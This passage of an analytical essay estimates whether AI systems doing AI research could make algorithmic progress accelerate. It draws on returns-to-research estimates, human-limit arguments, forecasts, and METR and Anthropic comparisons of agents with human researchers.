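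Jones describes this last effect with the harmonic mean, an average in which low values count most. Suppose productivity is 1 at every task, and AI then does half of the tasks instantly and for free. The ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean rises only to 2, because the remaining tasks still hold back overall productivity.

In the paper behind the talk, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Jones also lets researchers move money from the automated tasks to the others, which makes the gains larger. If machines initially account for a third of research spending and AI becomes infinitely good at its tasks, the most that progress can speed up is

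1 / (⅔ × ρ)²

where ρ (rho) is the share of current human tasks that people still do. The square appears because automation helps twice: fewer slow tasks remain, and each of them gets more of the budget.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None (existing machine tasks become perfect) | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

An AI that is brilliant at a quarter of human research tasks speeds up progress less than one that is good at nearly all of them. These figures are for the initial speed-up. Jones expects smaller long-run gains for technologies with a β above 0, such as computer chips, and automating tasks doesn't change β.

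The harmonic mean is the weak point of the calculation. Jones bases it partly on a study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that covers hundreds of scientific and technological fields, but that study varied the people in a team, not the machines. He also notes that computers perform about 10^17 times as many calculations per dollar as they did fifty years ago, while total factor productivity has only tripled. Statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics doesn't seem to advance ten times as fast. Both observations fit strong bottlenecks, but they also fit depletion, since better tools could have offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas and left the pace of research about the same.

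MacAskill and Moorhouse are more optimistic. They argue that overall technological progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in particle physics. They also expect abundant AI labour to design better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some experiments with simulations. These are good arguments about technology in general, but they don't help much with a single project that needs a particular experiment.

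Jones expects the largest effects in fields where all the work happens on a computer, such as software and machine learning. AI researchers in these fields don't need a physical laboratory, but they do need chips for training runs, which may still limit them. If labour and compute combine as a harmonic mean, which has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour can only double research effort.

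The work of AI researchers also still has to be checked. Jones points out that a score of 98% is excellent in an exam but may ruin a project in which every part has to work. If a project has 50 steps and the AI gets each of them right 98% of the time, all 50 are correct only 36% of the time. Reviewers are also least likely to notice mistakes outside their own expertise. A proposal that combines chemistry, medicine and statistics may need a specialist in each to check it, so reviewers may still face the burden of knowledge. AI researchers could escape this limit where a computer can check the result, or where other AI systems become reliable enough to do it.

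### Patel's puzzle

If narrow knowledge were the main obstacle to discovery, language models should have made many discoveries as soon as they had absorbed most of what people have written. In a 2023 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why they hadn't. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice connections between facts that pointed to a new medical treatment.

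A common and correct reply is that people also miss most of the connections between the things they know. But if a researcher can know two facts and still miss the connection between them, wide reading isn't enough, and the scarce ability is judging which facts to put together.

The essayist Gwern Branwen suggests in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) that models miss connections because they run only when given a task, while people's minds wander. He proposes a background process that repeatedly pairs concepts, looks for a link between them and discards uninteresting links.

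A million facts form about 500 billion pairs. At 1,000 tokens per pair, a model would need 5 × 10^14 tokens to consider them all, or roughly 50 days of OpenAI's estimated capacity, which is expensive but possible. Considering every combination of three facts would take about 46,000 years at the same capacity. Systematic daydreaming could therefore find simple connections that people have missed, but the model would still need good judgement to find more complicated ones. Even if only one pair in a million looked promising, people would have 500,000 proposals to check.

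The models of 2023 may not have been capable enough to use the knowledge they contained. Later results partly support this explanation, because AI systems have since made discoveries, most clearly in mathematics and software. Genewein and colleagues list formal proofs, faster algorithms and previously unknown security flaws among these discoveries. A computer can check the answer in nearly all of these cases, whereas a hidden connection in medicine needs a clinical test. Easy checking may therefore explain the pattern of discoveries at least as well as greater intelligence does.

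Some recent evidence still supports Patel. The company Prime Intellect had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun and reports that they were very good at combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ideas. If creativity means combining existing ideas, as Jones sees it, this difference is unexpected, unless the agents combined only methods that already looked similar.

The puzzle is evidence that narrow knowledge is not the only important obstacle, but it may still be one of several. If discovery requires breadth, judgement and testing, perfect breadth helps only to a limited extent while the other two stay the same. Having read everything therefore does not justify subtracting the whole effect of narrow expertise from β, because an AI system would get the full benefit only if it could also pick out the useful combinations.

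### Does AI widen the search?

Jones expects AI to lead people out of their narrow specialties. So far, its use in science seems to have narrowed the range of topics studied. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Hao and colleagues examined about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a range of topics about 5% narrower and 22% less engagement between scientists. They also found that work using AI moved towards areas with the most data.

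The large individual gains are hard to interpret, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The narrowing is more interesting, although 5% is a small effect. It is consistent with the claim that AI broadens what each person can do. If AI gives everyone the same guidance, each researcher may get further than before, but they may all end up working on the same problems.

Most of these scientists used AI as a tool for questions that people had chosen, so the study provides little evidence about which topics AI researchers would choose by themselves. Developers could assign AI researchers to neglected topics, which is much harder with human scientists, who have careers to think about. But AI researchers would also have a reason to crowd into areas with plenty of data, because they can test ideas quickly and cheaply there.

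## What progress made by human AI researchers can and cannot show

People have made nearly all the progress in AI algorithms so far. Forecasts of what AI researchers could do rely heavily on this record because AI systems don't yet have a long research record of their own. The human record shows roughly how much progress people got for their effort, and gives some hints about why each person achieved less over time. But applying the same r to AI researchers requires an assumption about human limits, and the best-known forecasts assume that AI researchers would face the same returns as people.

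### How researchers estimate r for AI

Estimating r requires measures of progress and research effort, and a way to relate the two. The usual measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency. For example, Eth and Davidson cite Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, which estimated that the efficiency of image recognition doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

Researchers usually measure effort by counting the people who publish in a field, or their papers. The simplest estimate of r, as for chips, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and the number of authors doubles every 12, r is 12/9, or about 1.3.

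Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, treat this ratio as a rough estimate and compare it with more elaborate methods. One of these fits a line to the logarithms of the data, which works well with a long series. They also add random variation to the idea production equation, because real progress fluctuates and sometimes jumps. They then look for the λ and β that make the observed history most likely if they have plenty of data, and use Bayesian inference if they have little. Bayesian inference starts from a range of plausible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

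Their best series comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They worked out how much less computing power each version between 2013 and 2024 needed to play as well as an earlier one. Efficiency rose gradually except in 2020, when it jumped because the programmers added neural networks.

The jump shows how hard it is to count research effort, because most of the work on neural networks had nothing to do with chess. One could count only the people working on the leading chess engines, or everyone working on game-playing programs. In a new field, narrow counts often grow much faster because they start from a lower base. If the narrow count doubles every year and the broad one every two years, the broad count gives an r twice as high for the same progress.

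Erdil and his co-authors suggest that any measure of effort should at least explain progress better than the assumption that effort makes no difference (λ = 0). Often, no available measure does. A measure can fail this test even if research contributes to progress, because when effort and efficiency both rise smoothly, it's hard to tell progress caused by extra effort from progress that would have happened anyway.

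### The estimates

Besiroglu's *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) was an early attempt to measure research productivity in AI. According to Matt Clancy's newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, it compared the number of people publishing papers in several areas of machine learning with progress on standard tests, including 56 measures for computer vision alone. That number rose, but progress didn't visibly speed up, so research productivity fell. Some of these tests measure accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, so progress on them has to slow down eventually even if better methods are still easy to find.

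Later estimates mostly avoid this problem by measuring efficiency. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), using the number of published papers to measure effort. The table compares these results with earlier estimates by Epoch. Eth and Davidson report the Epoch estimates, but give an interval only for computer vision. Satisfiability solvers are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan under constraints such as limited time or materials.

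| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (earlier estimate) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (earlier estimate) | 1.6 | – |
| Chess engines | 0.8 | – |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Language models (2025) | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer vision and reinforcement learning (2025) | 1.2 or higher | 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7 |

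Eth and Davidson add a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. For problems with large datasets, the median class of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the US grew by about 7% a year. This gives an r of about 4, which they recommend treating with great caution. Most programmers don't look for better algorithms, so their number is a poor measure of the effort that goes into finding them.

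Nearly all the central estimates are above 1, the level at which AI researchers could accelerate progress without more computers. But only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and its lower end is barely above it. Progress itself is also hard to measure precisely. Epoch's central estimate is that the training efficiency of language models doubled every 8 months, with an interval from 5 to 14 months. For a given growth in effort, r is almost three times as high if the doubling time is 5 months as if it is 14. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

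They therefore tried a second approach for language models, measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing budget since 2022. By their figures, staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute 3.7-fold. If compute makes up two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew threefold a year, which puts r just below 1. This measure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI builds on. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly at universities, so including them would raise r.

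All of these estimates may be too high for a fixed stock of chips, because compute was growing rapidly at the time. Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding compute fixed would cut their estimates to about a third, putting all the central values below 1. If labour can't replace experiments at all, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two results suggests, extra researchers would eventually stop helping.

### An exponent that is too high

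Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. For that to happen, people working at the same time would have to help each other far more than they duplicate each other's work. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier estimates that instead found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra effort. Ho and Whitfill themselves call a λ above 1 unrealistic.

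One likely explanation is that the calculation credits the papers with progress that came from growing compute. At OpenAI, compute doubled about 1.9 times a year and staff about 1.2 times. If the true λ were 1 and compute made up two-thirds of research effort, someone who counted only staff would get a λ of about 1.36 at these rates, close to the 1.40 in the data. The match is partly luck, since the 1.40 comes from papers in three fields, not one company's staff. But it shows that omitting compute could by itself explain the result.

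In this example, adding staff but no computers would give a λ of only 0.33 and an r about a quarter of the measured one, so the excess in λ also affects r.

Another explanation is that λ and β are hard to estimate separately from the data. If progress and effort both grow steadily, a λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505 fits as well as 1.40 with 1.01. The separate estimates then depend heavily on the Bayesian method's prior assumptions. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio of λ to β is still reasonably reliable.

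The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if AI researchers took over all the work and nothing else held them back. Each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before, so if the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

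### Human limits in a young field

If research productivity fell mainly because of the burden of knowledge, it should have fallen only slightly in a field as young as AI. Even the people who have worked with transformers longest have less than a decade's head start on newcomers.

Cunningham and colleagues use figures in which, each year, algorithmic efficiency tripled and the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold. On these figures, progress was steady while staff multiplied, so research productivity per person fell by a half to two-thirds every year. In chips, a much older field, it fell by 6.8% a year. Longer training can't explain such a rapid fall in AI, where most researchers have been in the field for only a few years.

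Splitting β makes this argument more exact. A person of given talent would have to become about 18% less effective every year while efficiency tripled for human limits to account for a quarter of a β of 1.01, and 33% less effective for them to account for half. The rough upper estimate for human limits across the economy was 2.6% a year, which would account for only about 3% of β in AI and raise r from 1.39 to 1.43. Knowledge about AI may well accumulate faster than knowledge in other fields, but it would have to accumulate many times faster to make a large difference.

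Falling average ability could matter more than the burden of knowledge, because AI companies have grown so quickly. In Ekerdt and Wu's data, the average ability of American researchers fell by about half while their number grew sixfold. If the same relation held at a company whose staff grew 2.3-fold a year, average ability would fall by 27% a year. That would explain about 40% of β and imply an r of roughly 2.3 for AI researchers. Average ability probably falls more slowly than that, though, because a few well-paid companies can hire excellent people from universities and other software firms, which a whole profession can't do.

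Comparing different kinds of software also casts some doubt on whether human limits are the main cause. People who write chess engines and satisfiability solvers have similar training and use similar computers, yet the central estimate of r is 0.8 for chess engines and 3.5 for satisfiability solvers. The gap suggests that r depends a lot on the problem itself, such as how much room for improvement is left.

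This comparison is weak evidence, however, partly because the estimates are so uncertain and partly because r depends on how one measures progress. For chips, r is about 5 if progress means transistors per unit of area, but only about 2.5 if it means transistors per unit of length, although the engineers and their discoveries are the same. Erdil and colleagues note that it is often unclear which measure of efficiency to use. The difference between an r of 3.5 in one field and 0.8 in another may therefore reflect the units as much as the difficulty of research. The argument from yearly losses is safer because it uses the same measure throughout a single field.

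A more direct approach is to look for signs of a growing burden of knowledge in AI papers. One analysis covered about 5,200 technical papers published between 1983 and 2023 in 12 long-running AI journals and conferences, and about 1,400 prominent preprints from 2012 onwards. The average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose, especially among the preprints. The analyst concluded that this burden is growing in AI, as it seems to be in mathematics and economics.

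A critic replied that academic culture is a better explanation. Universities now expect graduate students to publish more, which students can do by joining each other's projects. Expectations about the number of references in a paper have also changed. The analyst answered that inventors' teams have grown too, which academic habits can't explain. That is a fair point about the burden of knowledge in general, but it doesn't show why teams in AI research have grown.

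The analysis has other weaknesses. Training a large model takes many engineers, so teams could have grown because experiments got bigger. Authors also have far more papers to cite than in 1983, even if they need to know only a few of them. The analyst did not separate first-time authors from established ones, or look at researchers' ages and how often they change fields, which would be more informative. The results are compatible with a growing burden, but they don't show how large it is or how much it slows researchers down.

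The critic's point about publishing also matters for estimating r. If each person writes more papers because universities reward it, the number of papers grows faster than true research effort, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r are too low.

### What r would be without human limits

An AI researcher without human limits would face only the rest of β. If human limits account for a share s of β, r rises from λ/β to

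r = λ / (β × (1 − s))

The table shows the results of applying this to the average estimates of 1.40 and 1.01. The other assumptions are the same as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, including a first doubling that takes 4.5 months and no shortage of compute.

| Share of β due to human limits | β for AI researchers | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
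|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| A quarter | 0.76 | 1.85 | 64% | 11 months |
| Half | 0.51 | 2.77 | 54% | 9 months |

Nobody has measured this share for AI. On these figures, though, progress accelerates even if human limits explain none of the decline, so whether the decline comes from depletion or human limits affects only how fast progress accelerates. A tenfold speed-up in 9 months instead of 17 would leave much less time to react, but that difference is smaller than the difference between acceleration and slowdown.

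The share of β that comes from human limits matters most where r is somewhat below 1. For chess engines, with an r of 0.8, removing those limits would raise r to 1 if they account for only a fifth of β. The same is true at the lower end of Epoch's interval for computer vision. In some fields, removing even a modest human share could therefore turn a slowdown into steady or accelerating progress.

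Human limits would have to explain much more of β to make up for a fixed stock of computers. Cutting 1.39 to a third gives an r of 0.46, and human limits would then have to explain about 54% of β to bring r back to 1. They are also less able to explain β in this case, because they affect only the work that people do and not the computers that run their experiments. If labour makes up a third of research effort, people would have to become about 70% less effective every year to account for that much of β, which is very unlikely. If compute really reduces r this much, removing human limits probably wouldn't be enough to restore it.

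How researchers measure effort also affects the human share. Suppose that people struggle to keep up and write half as many papers. A count of authors still includes each of them as a full researcher, so the loss shows up as a higher β, whereas a count of papers falls by half and leaves β the same. Part of the effect of human limits may therefore be missing from the β that Ho and Whitfill estimated, and subtracting the full effect would count that part twice.

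### What the forecasts assume

Eth and Davidson say AI researchers will simply be the special case in which AI systems supply the research effort, so they apply the record of human research to AI without adjusting for human limits.

Eth and Davidson adjust r for other reasons. Epoch's figures leave out most improvements made after a model's main training, such as better fine-tuning and software that lets a model use tools. They think these could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which measures of efficiency don't fully capture, could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is therefore about 1 to 4. They then lower it to 0.5 to 2, since researchers would no longer have a growing supply of compute.

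If human limits explained a quarter of β, this range would become about 0.7 to 2.7. If they explained half, it would return to 1 to 4, because being free of those limits would cancel the reduction for fixed compute.

Eth and Davidson give an example of how much this could matter within a year. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and AI software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. If human limits accounted for 30% of β, r would be 1, and twelve monthly doublings would make the software about 4,000 times as efficient. Physical limits or slow training runs might well prevent such a large gain. But the share of β due to human limits, which nobody has measured, could still matter more than most of the quantities forecasters try to estimate.

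Using the human r unchanged is a reasonable starting point when the share is unknown. It would be too pessimistic about AI researchers if they escaped human limits and had no comparable limits of their own. It could also be too optimistic, because copies of one model may duplicate each other's work and miss the same ideas. The assumption deserves more attention than the part of one sentence that Eth and Davidson give it in their analysis.

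Cunningham and colleagues are more explicit about assuming that people, AI researchers and experiment compute all interact with existing progress in the same way. They make this assumption by combining the three into a single measure of research effort, and it lets them use data on human research to predict what AI researchers will achieve.

They then ask how much more productive research must become, for each gain in AI capabilities, for progress to accelerate by itself. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on this index than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7.

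The threshold follows from two estimates. First, doubling algorithmic efficiency appears to add about 4.5 points to the index. Second, efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1 and each doubling of efficiency requires twice as much effort as the last. Progress therefore keeps its pace if 4.5 more points double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. If each point adds more than that, progress accelerates.

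The team estimates that each additional point currently raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the benefits of AI for engineers were still uncertain. More recently, Anthropic's technical staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

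Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But they expect the gain per point to rise as AI systems take on more of the research.

Their threshold depends directly on r, so it changes if part of β doesn't apply to AI researchers. It also changes with the estimated speed of algorithmic progress, for which Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to 10-fold a year for all methods together. The table shows what different assumptions imply.

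| Assumption | r | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples each year, no human share | 1 | 15% |
| Human limits explain a quarter of β | 1.33 | 12% |
| Human limits explain half of β | 2 | 8% |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year, no human share | 2.1 | 7% |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, no human share | 0.37 | 42% |

If human limits explained a little over 40% of β, the threshold would fall enough for the estimated 9% to meet it. But this lower threshold would apply only once AI researchers did nearly all the work. People still do much of the research and would keep their limits, so AI progress wouldn't necessarily be accelerating by itself now. Uncertainty about the speed of past progress moves the threshold more than a large human share of β would.

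Research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham's team left this compute out of the calculation because it was probably still a small part of the total. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and progress isn't, r is lower than 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

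If ideas are simply running out, the threshold stays at 15% for AI researchers. If experiments are the main obstacle, the other half of the comparison, the 9%, could fall even as AI systems improve. The threshold already counts compute as part of research effort, but once AI researchers have to wait for chips, each point of capability adds less and less effort.

More data on human research wouldn't settle which of these cases applies. Cunningham and colleagues would like, among other data, measurements of the returns to spending on AI systems, people and mixed teams for real problems in training language models. If human limits matter, the returns to AI work should decline more slowly than the returns to human work as algorithms improve. Testing this requires comparing the two at several levels of algorithmic efficiency, with the same compute available to both, because an AI researcher may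 be better or worse than a person at a given moment and still face the same β.

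## How AI systems fare when they search for better AI methods

To distinguish a higher level of productivity from a slower decline, suppose that a unit of effort yields a proportional gain of c/A^β (taking λ = 1), where c is the searcher's level of productivity at a given stage and β is its rate of decline. The table compares a person with two hypothetical AI researchers, one with ten times the person's c and the other with half the person's β.

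| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Person (β = 1) | AI with a higher level (β = 1) | AI with a flatter decline (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The AI with the higher level stays ten times as productive as the person, which is compatible with pure depletion. The AI with the flatter decline starts no better than the person but is eight times as productive by the last row. Only a growing lead like this would suggest that human limits account for part of β.

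To detect whether AI systems' lead over human researchers grows as an algorithm improves, a study needs at least four measurements: the gain per unit of effort for both groups, on both an early and a late version of the same algorithm. Most tests so far include one or two of these.

In a note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) describes each person and AI agent by a curve of score against money spent. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by editing code and running experiments. A single score is enough if extra spending barely changes it, but otherwise the whole curve matters. The curves are hard to interpret when an agent's progress slows during a run, because the problem may have few good ideas left or this particular agent may have used up the ideas it can find.

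### Fast starts on research benchmarks

RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024, was an early attempt to draw such curves for people and agents. METR notes that agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. PaperBench, a 2025 test in which agents replicate AI papers, showed the same pattern. So the agents started ahead, but their progress slowed more sharply, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a searcher without human limits.

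Part of the difference probably comes from people's slow start. Newcomers spend their first hours learning the task, so their later hours look productive by comparison. One contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that his first record took about 70 hours, which he spent mostly on learning the code and how to submit an entry.

Agents have since improved a lot. Cunningham and colleagues summarise results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On optimisation problems, models now generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but they solve few of the complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

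The time budget at which people overtake agents has evidently grown, but it's hard to tell whether agents' returns to extra time now diminish more slowly. METR points out that most benchmarks of AI research include no human score, or only one at 8 or 40 hours. Beating a person's 40-hour score doesn't show that an agent would still be ahead after 400 hours.

Benchmarks also cover only part of research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe that benchmarks mainly test software engineering and largely leave out how researchers come up with ideas and choose between them. A shortage of ideas would probably be most noticeable in those two activities.

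### People and agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR has made the closest comparison so far, using the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants train a model to a fixed level of performance on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

In an April analysis, METR (2026) sorted these records by where their ideas came from. The first 20 mostly applied or adapted known techniques, and only one, a training method called Muon, originated in the speedrun. A third of the later records came from inventions.

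To estimate what this progress cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which together took 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record. Its figure of $2,500 for each 1% improvement corresponds to about 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. This cost stayed roughly constant while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Halving the training time doubles A, so if the cost of a 1% gain didn't rise, 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0.

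A β of 0 would mean that ideas were no harder for people to find at the end than at the start. METR calls this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. Before 2025, a 1% improvement cost only about $200, although contributors were then mostly copying techniques that others had already paid to discover. The estimates of effort are also uncertain. One contributor, with 18 records, mentioned about 500 hours of background thinking and conversation, which METR didn't count. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that the six records took. If later records needed more of this thinking than earlier ones, β is above 0.

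The interviews also suggest how β could be close to 0 even if ideas were running out. Both contributors felt that fewer ideas remained, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to roughly offset this. People may therefore have become better at searching as they went, which is the reverse of the burden of knowledge. If so, their returns hardly declined, and the speedrun is an awkward place to look for human limits that an AI researcher could escape.

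METR then started agents from record 78, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each agent had five days, 32 chips and up to $10,000 to spend on AI use and experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speedup that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The two best agents were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. At $2,500 per 1% speedup, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

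METR's summary measure is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same speedup. It is $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, or about 22 and 15 hours of human work. Because the human cost is so uncertain, METR repeated the calculation assuming that people need $1,000 or $10,000 for each 1% speedup. The results also show how each agent's speedup changes with budget, since dividing a horizon by the assumed human cost per 1% gives the agent's percentage speedup at that budget.

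| Agent | Money spent | Total speedup | Speedup per $1,000 since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | $120 | 0.12% | 1% |
| | $3,300 | 1.32% | 0.38% |
| | $14,400 | 1.44% | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.5 | $160 | 0.16% | 1% |
| | $2,300 | 0.92% | 0.36% |
| | $9,400 | 0.94% | 0.003% |

People gain about 0.4% per $1,000. Both agents began well above that rate, roughly matched it for two or three thousand dollars, and then almost stopped improving. The smallest figures are little more than noise, and the last budget for Opus 4.8 exceeds what METR planned to spend, so the figure for that budget presumably rests on the assumption that the curve stays flat. Still, later attempts by the same model clearly yielded far less than earlier ones.

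The agents' attempts also became repetitive. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, most of them permutations of a few settings, and Opus 4.8 kept adjusting dozens of settings after its last useful change. The speedrun's maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". He thought some changes were good, but would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, because the rest relied on tricks too closely fitted to the contest.

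Several things could make the agents look worse than they are. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs, and METR thinks its set-up was wasteful. Cheaper experiments would let the agents reach their plateau sooner, though METR doubts they would raise the plateau. The human figure leaves out computing costs, but this matters little because the two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on all their records. The age of the models is a bigger problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which all came out later.

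These flattening curves are a poor basis for estimating β. The agents raised A by only about 1.5%. For so small a rise to halve the gain per dollar, β would have to be about 47, whereas estimates from human AI research are around 1. The agents stopped because they could find no more ideas, but more ideas remained, since by July other contributors had beaten the agents' best times.

### Why a second run adds so little

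*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why running an agent twice isn't worth twice as much as running it once, even if the agent can beat a person at a cost of $1,000. The paper compares improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while a robot picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches.

Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach, p the rate at which people find apples, and q the rate at which the robot does. After spending x on people and y on robots, the share of apples left is

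h × e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) × e^(−px)

Robots and people both reduce the first term, but only people reduce the second. In the example below, the robot can reach 30% of the apples and picks ten times as many per dollar as a person does (h = 0.3, p = 0.1 and q = 1, with money in thousands of dollars).

| Money spent | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 19% |
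| $2,000 | 18% | 26% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 30% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 30% |

The robot leads until spending reaches about $3,400. After $5,000, it has picked nearly everything it can reach, so a second robot of the same height would find almost nothing. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that one agent can be worth a week of human work even though two agents aren't worth two weeks. λ may therefore be far below 1 for copies of one model working on one problem.

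Most models of AI research describe a field's progress with a single number, A. The apple-picking model needs two numbers, one for the improvements ("apples") still within an AI agent's reach and one for those still beyond it. Two equally efficient algorithms can therefore differ greatly in how much an agent could improve them. If only people have worked on an algorithm, it may have many improvements left that an agent could find, while an agent may already have found all of those in the other.

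A new model with a longer reach then produces a burst of progress, followed by another stall. Overall progress could still look smooth, because companies release models often and human discoveries create new openings for agents. For AI researchers as a group, how fast research gets harder would depend on how much farther each new model reaches and how many ideas lie in the part of the tree it opens up. Cunningham and Shetty's condition for explosive progress is that each doubling of the length of task an agent can complete improves research enough for the next generation to more than double that length again.

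The model fits the speedrun well, but the two aren't independent. Cunningham and Shetty both work at METR and helped write the NanoGPT study, which draws partly on their model. In one passage they value agents' work on a well-optimised problem at about a week of professional labour, and in another at about a month, while the speedrun suggests two or three days. The model also assumes that people can reach every apple, which excludes from the start the possibility that AI researchers find something people couldn't.

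Comparing agents at several stages of the same algorithm would be a better test of their β, but when METR tried an earlier stage, record 12 from November 2024, the agents seemed to know later records. One said it would apply known speedrun improvements. More recent versions avoid this problem, but they already include work by AI systems, such as record 72, so some of the ideas that agents would find most easily have been used. A company could avoid both problems by using private code that its models have never seen and no agent has improved.

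### Large speedups from unoptimised code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

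Each model starts again from the original code, so the 52-fold speedup doesn't build on the threefold one. Successive models improved rapidly on this one problem, but the results don't show whether a single model's gains shrink as it keeps working, and the human figure is only a single data point.

The size of the model's lead over people depends on the missing part of that curve. A 4-fold speedup is two doublings, and a 52-fold speedup is about 5.7. If a person takes eight hours for the first two doublings and every doubling is equally hard, all 5.7 would take about 23 hours. If each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, they would take about 136 hours. Some people might also get stuck well short of a 52-fold speedup.

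These large speedups also depend on a slow starting point. Opus 4.8 managed only 1.5% on the speedrun, where people had already made the code 31 times as fast. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is loose. But a 52-fold speedup of unoptimised code doesn't mean a model could do anything similar for code that experts have spent two years optimising.

Agents have also improved some code that experts had already worked on. Cunningham and Shetty collect several examples:

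- AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the best versions, sped up an important kernel in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%. (A kernel is a small program that performs one calculation on a chip.) It also found a better way to schedule jobs, which freed 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.
- TTT-Discover, a method in which a model keeps learning while it works on a problem, beat the best human versions of another kernel by more than 15%.
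- Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch let an agent change the training code for a small language model for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%.

Karpathy says he hadn't found the agent's improvements himself, though he doesn't consider them groundbreaking research. About 3% of the agent's changes succeeded, but we can't tell whether successes became rarer without knowing when each one occurred. The totals for AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover have the same limitation, because they give only the final result of each search.

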